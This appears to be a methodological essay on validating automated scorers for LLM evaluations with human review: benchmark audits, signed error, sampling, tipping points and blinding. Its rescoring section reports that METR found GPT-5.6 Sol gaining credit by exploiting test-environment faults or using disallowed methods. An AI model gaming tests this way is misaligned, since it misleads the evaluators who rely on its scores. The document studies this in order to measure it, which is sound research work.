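The audit found material flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one test imports a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

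OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. If all of them are sound, 82 of the 500 are flawed, or 16.4%. If all of them are flawed, and OpenAI was right about the 56 it cleared, 88.8% are flawed. The audit therefore bounds the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark but doesn't estimate it.

For tests that reject correct code, the true share is probably much closer to the lower bound, because such tests make models fail and the audited problems were chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. Other tests are too lenient and accept code that doesn't work. Problems that have lenient tests are more likely to be among those o3 solved consistently, which the engineers never saw. METR's maintainers did find non-working code among changes that had passed the tests.

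The engineers also reviewed tasks rather than the models' outputs, so the share of flawed tasks isn't a measure of how many scores are wrong. A model can fail a flawed task because its code is wrong, or pass it despite the flaw. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had seen information about them in training. Reviewers would have to read a random sample of a model's passing and failing outputs to learn how often the tests score its code incorrectly.

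OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as potentially broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark). A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

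These percentages have the same limitation as the 8.0% for arm A. Neither deeper review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so if the engineers' labels are right, 34.1% is a minimum. If a tenth of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the total would be about 40%.

The engineers might also have been too strict. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task, and they had no unflagged tasks for comparison. If OpenAI had mixed in randomly chosen unflagged tasks without identifying them, it could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken. The company didn't need that precision for its main decision, to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark, because having roughly 30% of tasks broken would be reason enough.

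### Reviewing failures and disputed answers

Reviewing only the answers that a scorer marks wrong creates a similar problem in reverse. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A string-matching program compared their answers with a key and could mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as "50%" where the key had "fifty per cent".

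In a pilot, Pall had Gemini 2.5 Flash review answers that the program had marked wrong. It accepted 685 of the 874 it judged. This kind of review can only raise a model's score, because it leaves out the answers that the program marked right.

Pall then had another model, phi4-mini, judge all 4,128 answers to three of the four question types, including those the program had passed. It rejected 2.8% to 13.5% of the passed answers, depending on which model had written them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked last under string matching, tied for first when phi4-mini could only pass answers the program had failed, and tied for seventh when phi4-mini could also reject answers the program had passed. The judges here were models, but experts who read only the failures would also correct the scores in only one direction.

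Pall also reviewed 238 items by hand to check the two judges, Gemini and phi4-mini. These were the 174 items on which the judges disagreed and 64 controls, eight from each of eight groups. On the disputed items, Pall agreed with Gemini 99 times and with phi4-mini 75 times.

Pall says that the 238 items are "not a random draw" and doesn't use them to estimate an overall error rate. Such an estimate would be misleading. Phi4-mini had judged 222 of the items, and its verdict matched Pall's on 116 (52%). That rate is low because most of the 222 were disputes between the two judges, who agreed on 80% of all the answers that both had read. Pall agreed with phi4-mini on 41 of the 48 controls it had judged.

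Two outside reviewers, who didn't know which model had produced each output or what the judges had decided, also read 62 of the disputed items. They agreed with each of the two judges almost equally often, as Pall had on the same items. This suggests that Pall's judgements weren't unusual, but adding reviewers doesn't make a selected sample representative.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance does little to settle how much human review a study needs. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is meant to encourage voluntary adoption of consistent practices, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also describes the practices as voluntary. The draft therefore doesn't require anyone to have a set number of outputs reviewed. International guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network for AI measurement and evaluation, covers automatically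 graded tests but not the interpretation of results.

*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), summarises CAISI's joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others on building automated scanners for transcripts. The post recommends designing and validating a scanner in repeated rounds, but gives no sample size or number of reviewers. A team that follows this advice should check the final scanner on a fresh random sample.

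### Dividing a fixed budget

The time a review takes depends on the number of outputs, the number of reviewers per output and the length of each reading. At three minutes per reading, two experts need a combined 19 hours for the 190 answers in arm A. Reviewing all the flagged answers and a tenth of the others in both arms means reading 416 answers, which takes about 42 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 2,000.

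Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a sample between groups:

$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{c_h}}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of outputs to review from group $h$, $N_h$ is the size of the group, $p_h$ is its share of true cases, and $c_h$ is the time it takes to review one output. Reviewers should read more outputs from a group that is large, contains a mixture of cases and non-cases, or has outputs that are quick to read.

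For arm A, with equal reading times, the rule puts only about a fifth of the 190 reviews on flagged answers. The table compares this with two other plans, using the rates from the example:

| Plan | Flagged answers read | Unflagged answers read | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 100 | 90 | 1.6 |
| Match each group's share of all answers | 19 | 171 | 1.4 |
| Best split | 38 | 152 | 1.3 |

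Reading every flagged answer is the least precise of the three plans. It removes the uncertainty about the 100 flagged answers, but most of the uncertainty comes from the other 900. The difference in precision is modest, however, and the bank may still have reason to read them all, because each confirmed flag is a forbidden promise that the compliance team will want to see.

The best split also depends on rates that nobody knows before the review. If the scorer missed promises in only 0.5% of unflagged answers, the best split would be about 73 flagged and 117 unflagged. A team can estimate these rates with a small pilot, but it should reserve a substantial part of the budget for unflagged outputs regardless, because reviewing the flagged ones can take up all the available time. In a study with 20,000 flagged outputs, two experts would need 2,000 hours to read them all, so the team should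 sample these too.

With one expert per answer instead of two, the bank could review 380 answers from arm A in the same 19 hours. If the experts read all 100 flagged answers and 280 unflagged ones, the standard error would fall from 1.6 points to 0.8. Each unflagged answer they reviewed would represent about three unflagged answers instead of ten, so a single wrong label would also change the estimate less. But, as in *RECLAIM*, the researchers couldn't measure how often the experts disagree.

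A compromise is to have a second expert read a random part of the sample, including answers in which the first expert found no promise. If the second expert checks only the promises the first one found, the review can correct false alarms but not missed promises. Reading only the scorer's flags has the same problem.

OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified had at least six engineers review each of 138 difficult problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. OpenAI had used three engineers per problem when it built the benchmark in 2024. With three per problem in the audit, the same 828 reviews could have covered all 138 difficult problems and a random sample of 138 from the other 362. Each verdict would have been less certain, but OpenAI could have estimated how many of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed.

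## Whether scoring error changes the comparison

Even an exact count of a benchmark's flawed problems wouldn't show whether one model is better than another, because the flaws could affect both models equally or mostly one of them. A scorer's overall accuracy has the same limitation. Once the bank's experts have reviewed both arms, their labels suggest that the pattern search scores 95% of the answers correctly in arm A and 94% in arm B. The remaining errors are enough to explain most of the difference between the two prompts, even though most teams would be content with that accuracy.

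### Signed error

A false positive raises an arm's count and a missed case lowers it. The signed error is their net effect on the arm's rate. If $p$ is the true rate in an arm, and the miss rate is the share of true cases that the scorer doesn't flag, the signed error is

$$b = \text{FPR} \times (1-p) - \text{miss rate} \times p$$

The scorer therefore reports $p + b$ instead of $p$, and the reported difference between two arms is

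$$(p_B + b_B) - (p_A + b_A) = (p_B - p_A) + (b_B - b_A)$$

The error in the reported difference equals one signed scoring error minus the other, so equal errors cancel, however large they are.

A scorer that is 95% accurate in both arms can still distort the difference between them by 10 points. This happens if all its errors are false positives in one arm, which raises that arm's score by 5 points, and misses in the other, which lowers that arm's score by 5. Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts both kinds of error together, whereas the signed error subtracts misses from false positives.

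### The result for the bank

In arm B, the pattern search flagged 140 answers, and the experts confirm 98 of them as promises. They also read a random sample of 86 of the 860 unflagged answers and find 2 promises, which implies about 20 among all 860. The estimated total is 118 promises, or 11.8% of answers, compared with an estimated 11.0% in arm A. Correcting for scoring error reduces the difference between the arms from 4.0 percentage points to 0.8.

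| | Arm A | Arm B | Difference (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 points |
| False positives | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Missed promises, estimated | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Signed error | −1.0 point | +2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Rate after review | 11.0% | 11.8% | 0.8 points |

False positives account for 2.2 (95% interval 0.7 to 3.7) of the 3.2 points. This part of the result is fairly solid because the experts read every flag. The other 1.0 point comes from missed promises and rests on five sentences, three in arm A and two in arm B.

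The unflagged samples alone give the 0.8-point difference a standard error of about 2.1 points. Random variation in the questions and answers raises it to about 2.5, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −4.2 to 5.8. This interval includes both zero and the original 4.0, so the review neither confirms nor refutes the primary result. It would be misleading to report that the difference disappeared under blinded review, and equally misleading to report that the review was consistent with the original finding, although the bank could defend either statement with these numbers.

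Reading more answers would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. If the experts read half the unflagged answers in each arm, the whole review would take two people a combined 112 hours. If the estimate stayed at 0.8 points, the interval would then run from −2.3 to 3.9, just excluding 4.0. Even if they read all 2,000 answers, it would still run from −2.0 to 3.6. The bank would need about 12,000 questions in each arm, all correctly labelled, to distinguish a real difference of 0.8 points from zero.

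### Equal and unequal error rates

When the scorer has the same recall and false-positive rate in both arms, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (recall minus the false-positive rate). Suppose recall is 80%, the false-positive rate is 5%, and the true rates are 10% in the first arm and 20% in the second. The measured rates are then 12.5% and 20.0%, which shrinks the difference from 10 points to 7.5. The error in the measured rate still differs between the arms (+2.5 points in the first and zero in the second) because the second arm has more cases to miss and fewer non-cases to flag by mistake.

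As long as the scorer does better than chance, error rates that are equal across the conditions being compared can't create a difference or reverse one. They make real differences smaller and easier to miss, so they are mainly a concern for studies that find no difference.

Differential error can do much more damage. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the reported difference in a way that separates the two effects. Written for the bank's two arms, it is

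$$(\text{recall}_A - \text{FPR}_A)(p_B - p_A) + (\text{recall}_B - \text{recall}_A)\,p_B + (\text{FPR}_B - \text{FPR}_A)(1 - p_B)$$

The first term is the true difference after shrinkage, and the other two come from differences in the error rates. On the experts' estimates, recall was 73% in arm A and 83% in arm B, and the false-positive rates were 2.2% and 4.8%. The three terms are then 0.6, 1.2 and 2.2 points, which add up to the reported 4.0, so only 0.6 points would reflect a real difference between the prompts.

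A reversal happens when the sum of the last two terms is larger than the first term and has the opposite sign. Close comparisons are the most vulnerable because their first term is small. The split also explains why using one arm's error rates to correct the other can make the estimate worse. If the bank corrected arm B with arm A's rates, using the Rogan-Gladen formula, it would estimate 16.7% for arm B and a difference of 5.7 points, which is even further from 0.8 than the raw difference.

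Li measured how often scoring error changes the comparison between a coding agent and its previous version. Three language models judged the code from 20 such pairs on 250 tasks, and Li compared their verdicts with test results. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error detectably differed between the two versions. In eight, the judge's interval indicated an upgrade that the test results couldn't establish. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference scoring ignored, so the two scoring methods used partly different definitions of success.

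The judges also accepted more failed code from the more capable agents, perhaps because those agents' mistakes look more like good work. Each judge model stayed the same, so changes in the agents' outputs were enough to change its error rates. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Li's reference labels come from tests, which can be wrong too, and human review of the code is still pending.

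Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from the reference labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one, and some significant results had the wrong sign. The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the threshold for statistical significance. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold. Labelling accuracy was a weaker predictor, and even highly accurate models led to some wrong conclusions.

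An inaccurate scorer can still produce a correct comparison. In tests on law and engineering questions, Fiedler found cases where a judge's estimates of two models' accuracy were wrong by similar amounts, so the difference came out right by luck. In another case, the judge overestimated one model and was nearly right about the other, and the entire interval for the difference lay above the true value.

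The scorer itself can also change during a study. Partway through data collection for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the model judge began to rely less on evidence and call more citations fabricated. If a study collects one arm mostly before such a shift and the other mostly after it, the shift will look like a difference between the arms. Before fitting any model, the researchers specified a test of whether the shift affected the conditions differently. The testing showed that something differed between the periods before and after the shift, but not which way this biased the results, because the two periods contained different items. They also had a smaller set of items judged again to measure the errors directly. This detected no differential error, but with only about 62 items per condition, they don't claim that there was none. A frozen pattern search avoids this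 kind of shift but can still have Li's problem.

### Crayton's study of prompt comparisons

Ancil Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* tested whether scoring error changed specific differences between prompts. Its reference raters were two language models, not people, so it can show that an automatic scorer and another automated reader disagree about a comparison, but not which is right.

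The study asked six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, to test whether pressure from the user, such as insisting that a film is real, leads models to make things up. The outcome was whether a response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. A program applied fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The primary rater, Mistral Large 3, and a second rater, MiniMax M3, then labelled samples of the responses without seeing the automatic labels or the names of the hypotheses.

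Crayton first had the primary rater label a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 from each of six prompt conditions. The scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An F1 of 1 means no errors, so most readers would take 0.916 as a sign of a good scorer. F1 ignores the non-cases that the scorer gets right, however, and doesn't record whether the errors raise or lower the count. The results by condition were much less even:

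| Condition | False positives among non-cases | False-positive rate | Missed cases | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | 0 of 27 | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | 3 of 10 | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | 0 of 23 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | 1 of 16 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | 0 of 20 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 0 of 28 | +2.1 |

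On these figures, a comparison of the Spontaneous and Soft cue conditions would be off by almost 19 points. But the counts are tiny, and a test found no significant difference among the six false-positive rates (p = 0.11). Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would require about 292 non-cases per condition.

A second sample, the stress audit, had 550 responses. It deliberately included more ambiguous responses and more responses to prompts that put pressure on the model, so it doesn't represent the study as a whole. Pooled F1 was only 0.669. In the Authority condition, 63% of flags were correct in the stress audit, compared with 97% in the balanced audit. The choice of sample even changed the direction of one comparison. By the primary rater's labels, unsupported claims were 25.0 points more common under Authority than under Existence in the balanced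 audit, but 5.0 points less common in the stress audit.

The most useful audit used matched cases. Crayton took 300 combinations of model and question, each with responses to four follow-up prompts, and had both raters label all 1,200 responses. Because the questions and models were the same for every prompt, a difference in difficulty couldn't explain the results. The Neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. Certainty-only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Confidence also said that the thing asked about existed and requested an answer without hedging. The fourth prompt told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly.

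| Difference in unsupported claims (points) | Automatic score | Primary rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | 9.3 | 2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | 2.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | 11.3 | 7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | 10.7 |
| Confidence minus assumed existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The automatic score overstated the first difference by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. That interval excludes zero, so the scoring error is reasonably well established relative to the primary rater, although it remains unclear whether the Certainty-only prompt has any effect. The other two differences kept their direction with both raters, so rejecting the scorer because of the first result would have meant discarding two usable ones. A team that relied on the scorer's F1 would have published a 9.3-point effect with little evidence to support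 it.

Crayton also tried to correct the Confidence-Neutral difference using the error rates from the balanced audit, with a separate Rogan-Gladen correction for each prompt. The estimate fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Forty-eight responses per prompt were far too few. Direct labels on the matched cases gave a much clearer result but required 2,400 ratings. At the bank's three minutes per reading, human review of those cases would take 120 hours. That is feasible for many studies and would have removed the main doubt about this one.

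### Checking only one condition

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* asked four models about the same statistics, once as an academic question and once as a request for management advice. A model judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for how carefully it treated cause and effect, with 2 or more counted as cautious. Human review was limited to 50 responses, which the author, an econometrician, also scored. The author and the judge agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.786.

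All 50 outputs the author labelled came from Claude Opus 4.7 in the advice condition. They can help estimate the judge's signed error there, but the study's main result is the difference between the advice and academic conditions. This check couldn't have shown whether the judge scored academic prose too generously.

The main result would probably survive scoring error because the difference is so large. The judge found caution in all 60 of Claude Opus 4.7's academic responses and in 11 of its 60 advice responses. To close that gap, 49 of the 120 verdicts would have to be wrong in the same direction. Comparisons between models are more sensitive to such error. In the advice condition, the highest and lowest rates, 18.3% and 6.7%, differ by only seven responses out of 60. The judge was also Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models under test, and the human check can't show whether it scored its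 competitors by the same standard. The study doesn't claim a difference between the models.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. Three people who hadn't seen the model judge's scores rated a sample of work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The researchers compared the judge's average with the human average for each model family, which directly checks signed error. They chose the sample size with a pilot of 18 submissions, one from every combination of model and framing.

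### How many labels would have to change

A team can run a tipping-point analysis, which counts the label changes needed to alter a conclusion, without knowing which labels are wrong. Crayton's matched comparisons each use 600 labels, 300 per prompt, and the smallest number of changes that would bring each difference to zero is:

| Comparison | Labels that must change | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
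| Certainty-only and Neutral | 7 | 1.2% |
| Confidence and Neutral | 21 | 3.5% |
| Confidence and assumed existence | 50 | 8.3% |

These counts restate the differences (2.3% of 300 is 7) and are useful when compared with how often raters disagree. Crayton's two raters disagreed on 4.75% of all 1,200 responses. At that rate, they would disagree on about 28 of 600 labels, which is more than 7 or 21 but fewer than 50. If the true rate under each prompt could be 5 points higher or lower than the primary rater's labels indicate, only the third difference would be certain to keep its direction.

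The tipping point is a worst case, because it assumes that every wrong label favours the same side. The raters' actual disagreements did not all do so, and the second rater's labels increased the difference between Confidence and Neutral from 7.0 to 10.7 points. A low tipping point is therefore a reason to get more labels, not evidence that the result is wrong.

Removing 40 flags from arm B would eliminate the bank's original difference, but removing 13 would be enough for its 95% interval to include zero. The experts found 22 more false positives in arm B than in arm A, so correcting the false positives alone makes the difference statistically insignificant. The corrected difference is far more fragile because each unflagged answer in the audit sample represents ten. If the experts had rejected one of the two missed promises in arm B, the estimate would have moved from +0.8 to −0.2 points.

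### Two cases of rescoring

*DecisionTraceBench* (Du, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems reconstruct the course of a decision from recordings of financial conversations in Chinese. The language model Astra judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. A second model, Kimi-K3, reviewed Astra's judgements, and a person settled disagreements between the two. Fixed code then calculated the scores.

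To see how much the judgements mattered, the researchers recalculated the scores, accepting all of Kimi-K3's objections and its decisions on cases that Astra had left open. Across 41 conditions, the largest change was 1.81 percentage points, when the score for Astra's own answers from written scripts without speaker labels rose from 28.99% to 30.80%. With speaker labels, its score rose from 38.72% to 40.50%.

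Both scores rose by almost the same amount, so the signed errors nearly cancelled and the benefit of speaker labels barely changed, from 9.73 points to 9.70. A 1.81-point shift in only one score could still reverse the order of closer results, such as the 9.80% and 11.09% scored by two systems that used the same model but different transcription software. Du and colleagues don't claim a difference between those two systems.

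The test was also lenient, because Kimi-K3 saw Astra's verdict and reasons and could object only by pointing to a specific error. A reviewer working blind might have disagreed more often. One person later checked every match that changed, but that check would not catch errors that both models missed.

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a very different outcome. In June, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In some runs, the model had gained credit by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task didn't allow. METR calls this cheating, and the result depends heavily on how it counts those runs:

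| Treatment of the runs judged to be cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the runs as failures is METR's standard method, so it didn't have to choose a rule after seeing the numbers. But it considers none of the three measurements robust. The first depends on how well METR detects cheating, and the second leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

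The choice also affects comparisons with other models. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. A scorer that accepted these runs would therefore favour GPT-5.6 Sol over its competitors, making the error differential. The disagreement is also about the study's endpoint. A disallowed success is a false positive if the endpoint is whether a model can do the task as set, but a correct positive if it is whether the model can get the tests to pass by any means. Human reviewers can report what happened in a run, but the protocol has to specify the endpoint.

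### Rules for disagreement

Crayton recommends setting the rules for disagreement in advance for each comparison a study plans to report, with four possible decisions. The last is to "quarantine" a claim, which means withholding it. For the bank they might work like this:

| Decision | When it applies | What the bank could report |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | The comparison passes the rule set in advance | The new prompt produces more forbidden promises |
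| Qualify | It fails that rule but passes a weaker one, for example on direction alone | The new prompt produces more promises, but the search overstates the difference |
| Reject | A sufficiently reliable review contradicts the original claim | The search flags more answers, but the review contradicts the claimed increase in promises |
| Withhold | The review can't answer the question | The search flags more answers, and nobody yet knows whether promises are more common |

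A claim can be retained only if, in addition, both arms measure the same thing, the audit measures errors in each arm, and the audit's sample represents the outputs that the claim is about. Crayton withheld the comparison between Authority and Existence because the Existence prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so the two arms didn't measure the same thing. The difference was 15.0 points by the primary rater's labels on 100 matched pairs, with an interval that excluded zero, but more accurate labels can't make the two arms comparable.

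The bank's result belongs in the last row of the table. Its earlier rule, to make the claim only if the reviewed difference stayed above one point, would also block the claim, since the difference is 0.8 points. But that rule isn't a good one, because one more missed promise in arm B's sample would have raised the difference to 1.8 points and allowed the claim. A better rule would use the interval. It might retain the claim if the whole interval lies above zero, reject it if the whole interval lies below the smallest difference the bank cares about, and withhold it otherwise.

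Other reasonable rules would treat the same data differently. Dodd and Korn's audit for cancer trials requires the reviewed subset to show a convincing effect on its own, so an inconclusive review counts against the claim. Morris and colleagues allow a sensitivity analysis to have less power than the primary one, which suggests that an inconclusive review shouldn't count against the claim. A rule that only compared how often scoring errors occur in each arm would make the same mistake as relying on accuracy. It would probably accept the claim, because the search and the experts disagree on an estimated 5.0% of answers in arm A and 6.2% in arm B.

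The protocol therefore needs to specify what happens to the claim when the review is inconclusive. Letting the claim stand by default would allow a team to protect it by reviewing very little, while rejecting it by default would take the result away from every study that can't afford a large review. Withholding the claim while still publishing the score seems the fairest compromise, and it gives the team a reason to pay for enough review.

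### Whether a review should overturn the primary result

Letting a review overturn a prespecified result arguably defeats the purpose of naming a primary endpoint. By Morris and colleagues' test, if the reviewers' labels always override the score, the labels should have been the primary endpoint. Researchers may also be more likely to question a scorer when they dislike its result. And the review usually has a smaller sample, so it will often miss a real difference.

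The opposing argument is that readers care about promises, not flags. If a large review of both arms showed that the extra flags in arm B were mostly on sentences denying a guarantee, it would be absurd for the bank to announce that its new prompt produces more guarantees, regardless of its protocol.

Much of this conflict goes away if the bank separates the scorer's result from the claim based on it. The 4.0-point difference is a fact about the frozen rules, and no review should change it or move it to an appendix. The claim that the new prompt produces more promises also depends on the assumption that flags are a good enough stand-in for promises. A review that disproves this assumption should overturn the claim if it covers both arms, uses the endpoint's own definition and is precise enough to contradict the score. To be that precise, its interval has to exclude differences as large as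 the one claimed, not just fail to show a significant difference. The bank's interval doesn't exclude them.

The rule should also work in the other direction. If the scorer finds no difference and the experts find a clear one, equal error rates could plausibly have shrunk the difference, and the bank shouldn't be able to ignore the review because it preferred the null result. The experts' result shouldn't be presented as if it had been the primary finding, but the lack of a difference in flags would no longer support a claim that there was no difference in promises.

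According to the experts' labels, about 11% of answers from the old prompt and about 12% from the new one contain a forbidden promise. The compliance team would presumably want to fix that whichever prompt it keeps, so the bank can act before it settles the comparison.

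## Whether reviewers can be blinded and relied on

The bank's rates of 11% and 12% come from its experts' labels, and a small bias in those labels could produce the one-point difference between them. If the compliance officers expect trouble from the friendlier prompt and can tell which answers it produced, they might label one more answer in every hundred from arm B as a promise. That would increase the difference between the arms by one percentage point.

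### What researchers can hide

A reviewer can be blind to some things and not to others:

| What the reviewers don't know | Bias this guards against | How it could happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The arm | Reading doubtful answers in line with expectations about a condition | "You should do very nicely" counts as a promise only when the new prompt produced it |
| The model, or whether a person wrote the text | Trusting or distrusting a particular source | A reviewer goes easy on a chatbot she uses at home |
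| The hypothesis | Finding what the study hopes or fears to find | Reviewers search friendly answers harder |
| The scorer's verdict | Accepting the program's answer without much thought | A doubtful flag stands because the search raised it |
| Other reviewers' labels | Following a colleague, which also makes agreement look better than it is | A junior officer copies a senior one |

Researchers can easily hide the scorer's verdict and the other reviewers' labels by leaving them off the review sheet. The hypothesis is harder to hide because reviewers need the definition of a promise, which tells them what the study counts, but they don't need to know that the study compares two prompts. The arm and the model are often the hardest to hide, because reviewers can sometimes infer them from the text.

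### When the text reveals the arm

Models' answers differ in length, use of headings and lists, and common phrases. Some answers name the model or repeat part of its instructions. Researchers can delete names and put all answers in one layout, but this would not hide the friendly tone that the bank's new prompt adds. An editor who removed that tone from arm B's answers would probably also remove some of the half-promises, so the experts would be judging answers that no customer received.

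The bank would do better to leave the answers' wording unchanged and hide the hypothesis from reviewers. A reviewer may well notice that some answers are chattier than others, but she has little reason to treat them differently if she doesn't know that chattiness is being tested.

In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) present AQAT:RoB, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies where people evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. They warn that hiding the source of an answer may not be enough to blind evaluators, because AI-written text has recognisable features of style. They advise researchers to report whether the blinding worked, which can be checked, for example, by asking evaluators if they could identify the AI-written answer.

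Some clinical trials already have assessors guess each participant's group. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial by LeLaurin and colleagues in which these guesses were significantly associated with the real groups, possibly because participants had made remarks that revealed their group.

The bank could show each expert 100 answers from each arm, in random order, and ask which of two prompts produced each one. An expert who guessed would get about 100 of the 200 right. A score of 130 would be 65%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 72%, so the expert could recognise the prompt at least some of the time. Asking the experts to explain their choices would show which features to remove next time. The bank should run the test only after the labels are final, because the experts will learn from it that there are two prompts.

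A real difference between the arms can help reviewers guess which arm an answer came from, so a high guessing score doesn't prove that the labels are biased. If 60% of answers in one arm and 20% in the other contained a promise, a reviewer guessing from promises alone would be right 70% of the time. The bank's two rates are so close that promises would hardly help, and a score of 65% there would point to style. A score near 50% is reassuring even if the reviewers have strong prejudices, because they can't consistently apply them to one arm.

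### Evidence from clinical trials

In 2012 and 2013, Hróbjartsson and colleagues published comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors who had judged the same outcome in the same trial. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on how trial design affects results, reports their results. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times that from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), with lower values favouring the treatment. If blinded assessors found that a treatment had no effect, unblinded assessors would therefore typically have found that it cut the odds of a bad outcome by 36%. On rating scales, unblinded assessors made the treatment look better by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

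The bias seems to come mainly from generosity towards treated patients. According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors over-rated the treatment group. Doctors usually hope a new treatment works, but compliance officers who fear a new prompt could be biased in the opposite direction.

Other research has found little or no effect. In the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) found no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases* pooled four earlier comparisons of this kind and found a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), although the comparisons mix subjective and objective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 drug trials and found a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to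 1.07) for harms, and 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) for subjective harms alone.

Both findings can be right because the studies address different questions. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients, the treatment and the rest of the trial are also the same, so a consistent difference between their verdicts probably comes from what they knew. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and the researchers who ran those trials may have expected bias. Their results show that knowing a patient's treatment arm can change a verdict, but not how much it does so in a typical trial.

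Comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't provides far more data and a more typical mix of outcomes. However, the two groups tend to differ in other ways, such as their size or how carefully they assigned patients, and these differences can hide a bias or look like one. Some comparisons also count trials that didn't mention blinding as unblinded. If many of those trials did blind their assessors, the comparison would underestimate the effect of blinding. Biases that favour the treatment in some trials and the control in others can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero.

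*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, considered both kinds of evidence. It found, with low certainty, that a lack of assessor blinding may exaggerate benefits, based on 12 studies covering 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Three comparisons within trials led it to conclude, with moderate certainty, that a lack of assessor blinding probably does exaggerate them.

The comparisons within trials are more relevant to the bank, because whether a sentence amounts to a promise is a subjective judgement. The size of the effect may be different for text than for patients, but researchers who study text can measure it by giving the same answers to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group which prompt produced each answer. At three minutes per answer, 200 answers would take each reviewer ten hours.

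*Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it is in the data. Many trials can't redo a biased assessment because the patient's condition on that day can no longer be observed. A chatbot's answer doesn't change, so new reviewers can assess it without the labels.

### Physicians rating answers from AI models

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings of AI answers. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 questions from their own practice to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical service, and rated the answers knowing which model had written each. They then sent 25 new questions to the researchers, who got answers from the same three models and wrote one answer to each question by hand. The researchers gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style,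 and the physicians rated them without knowing the source.

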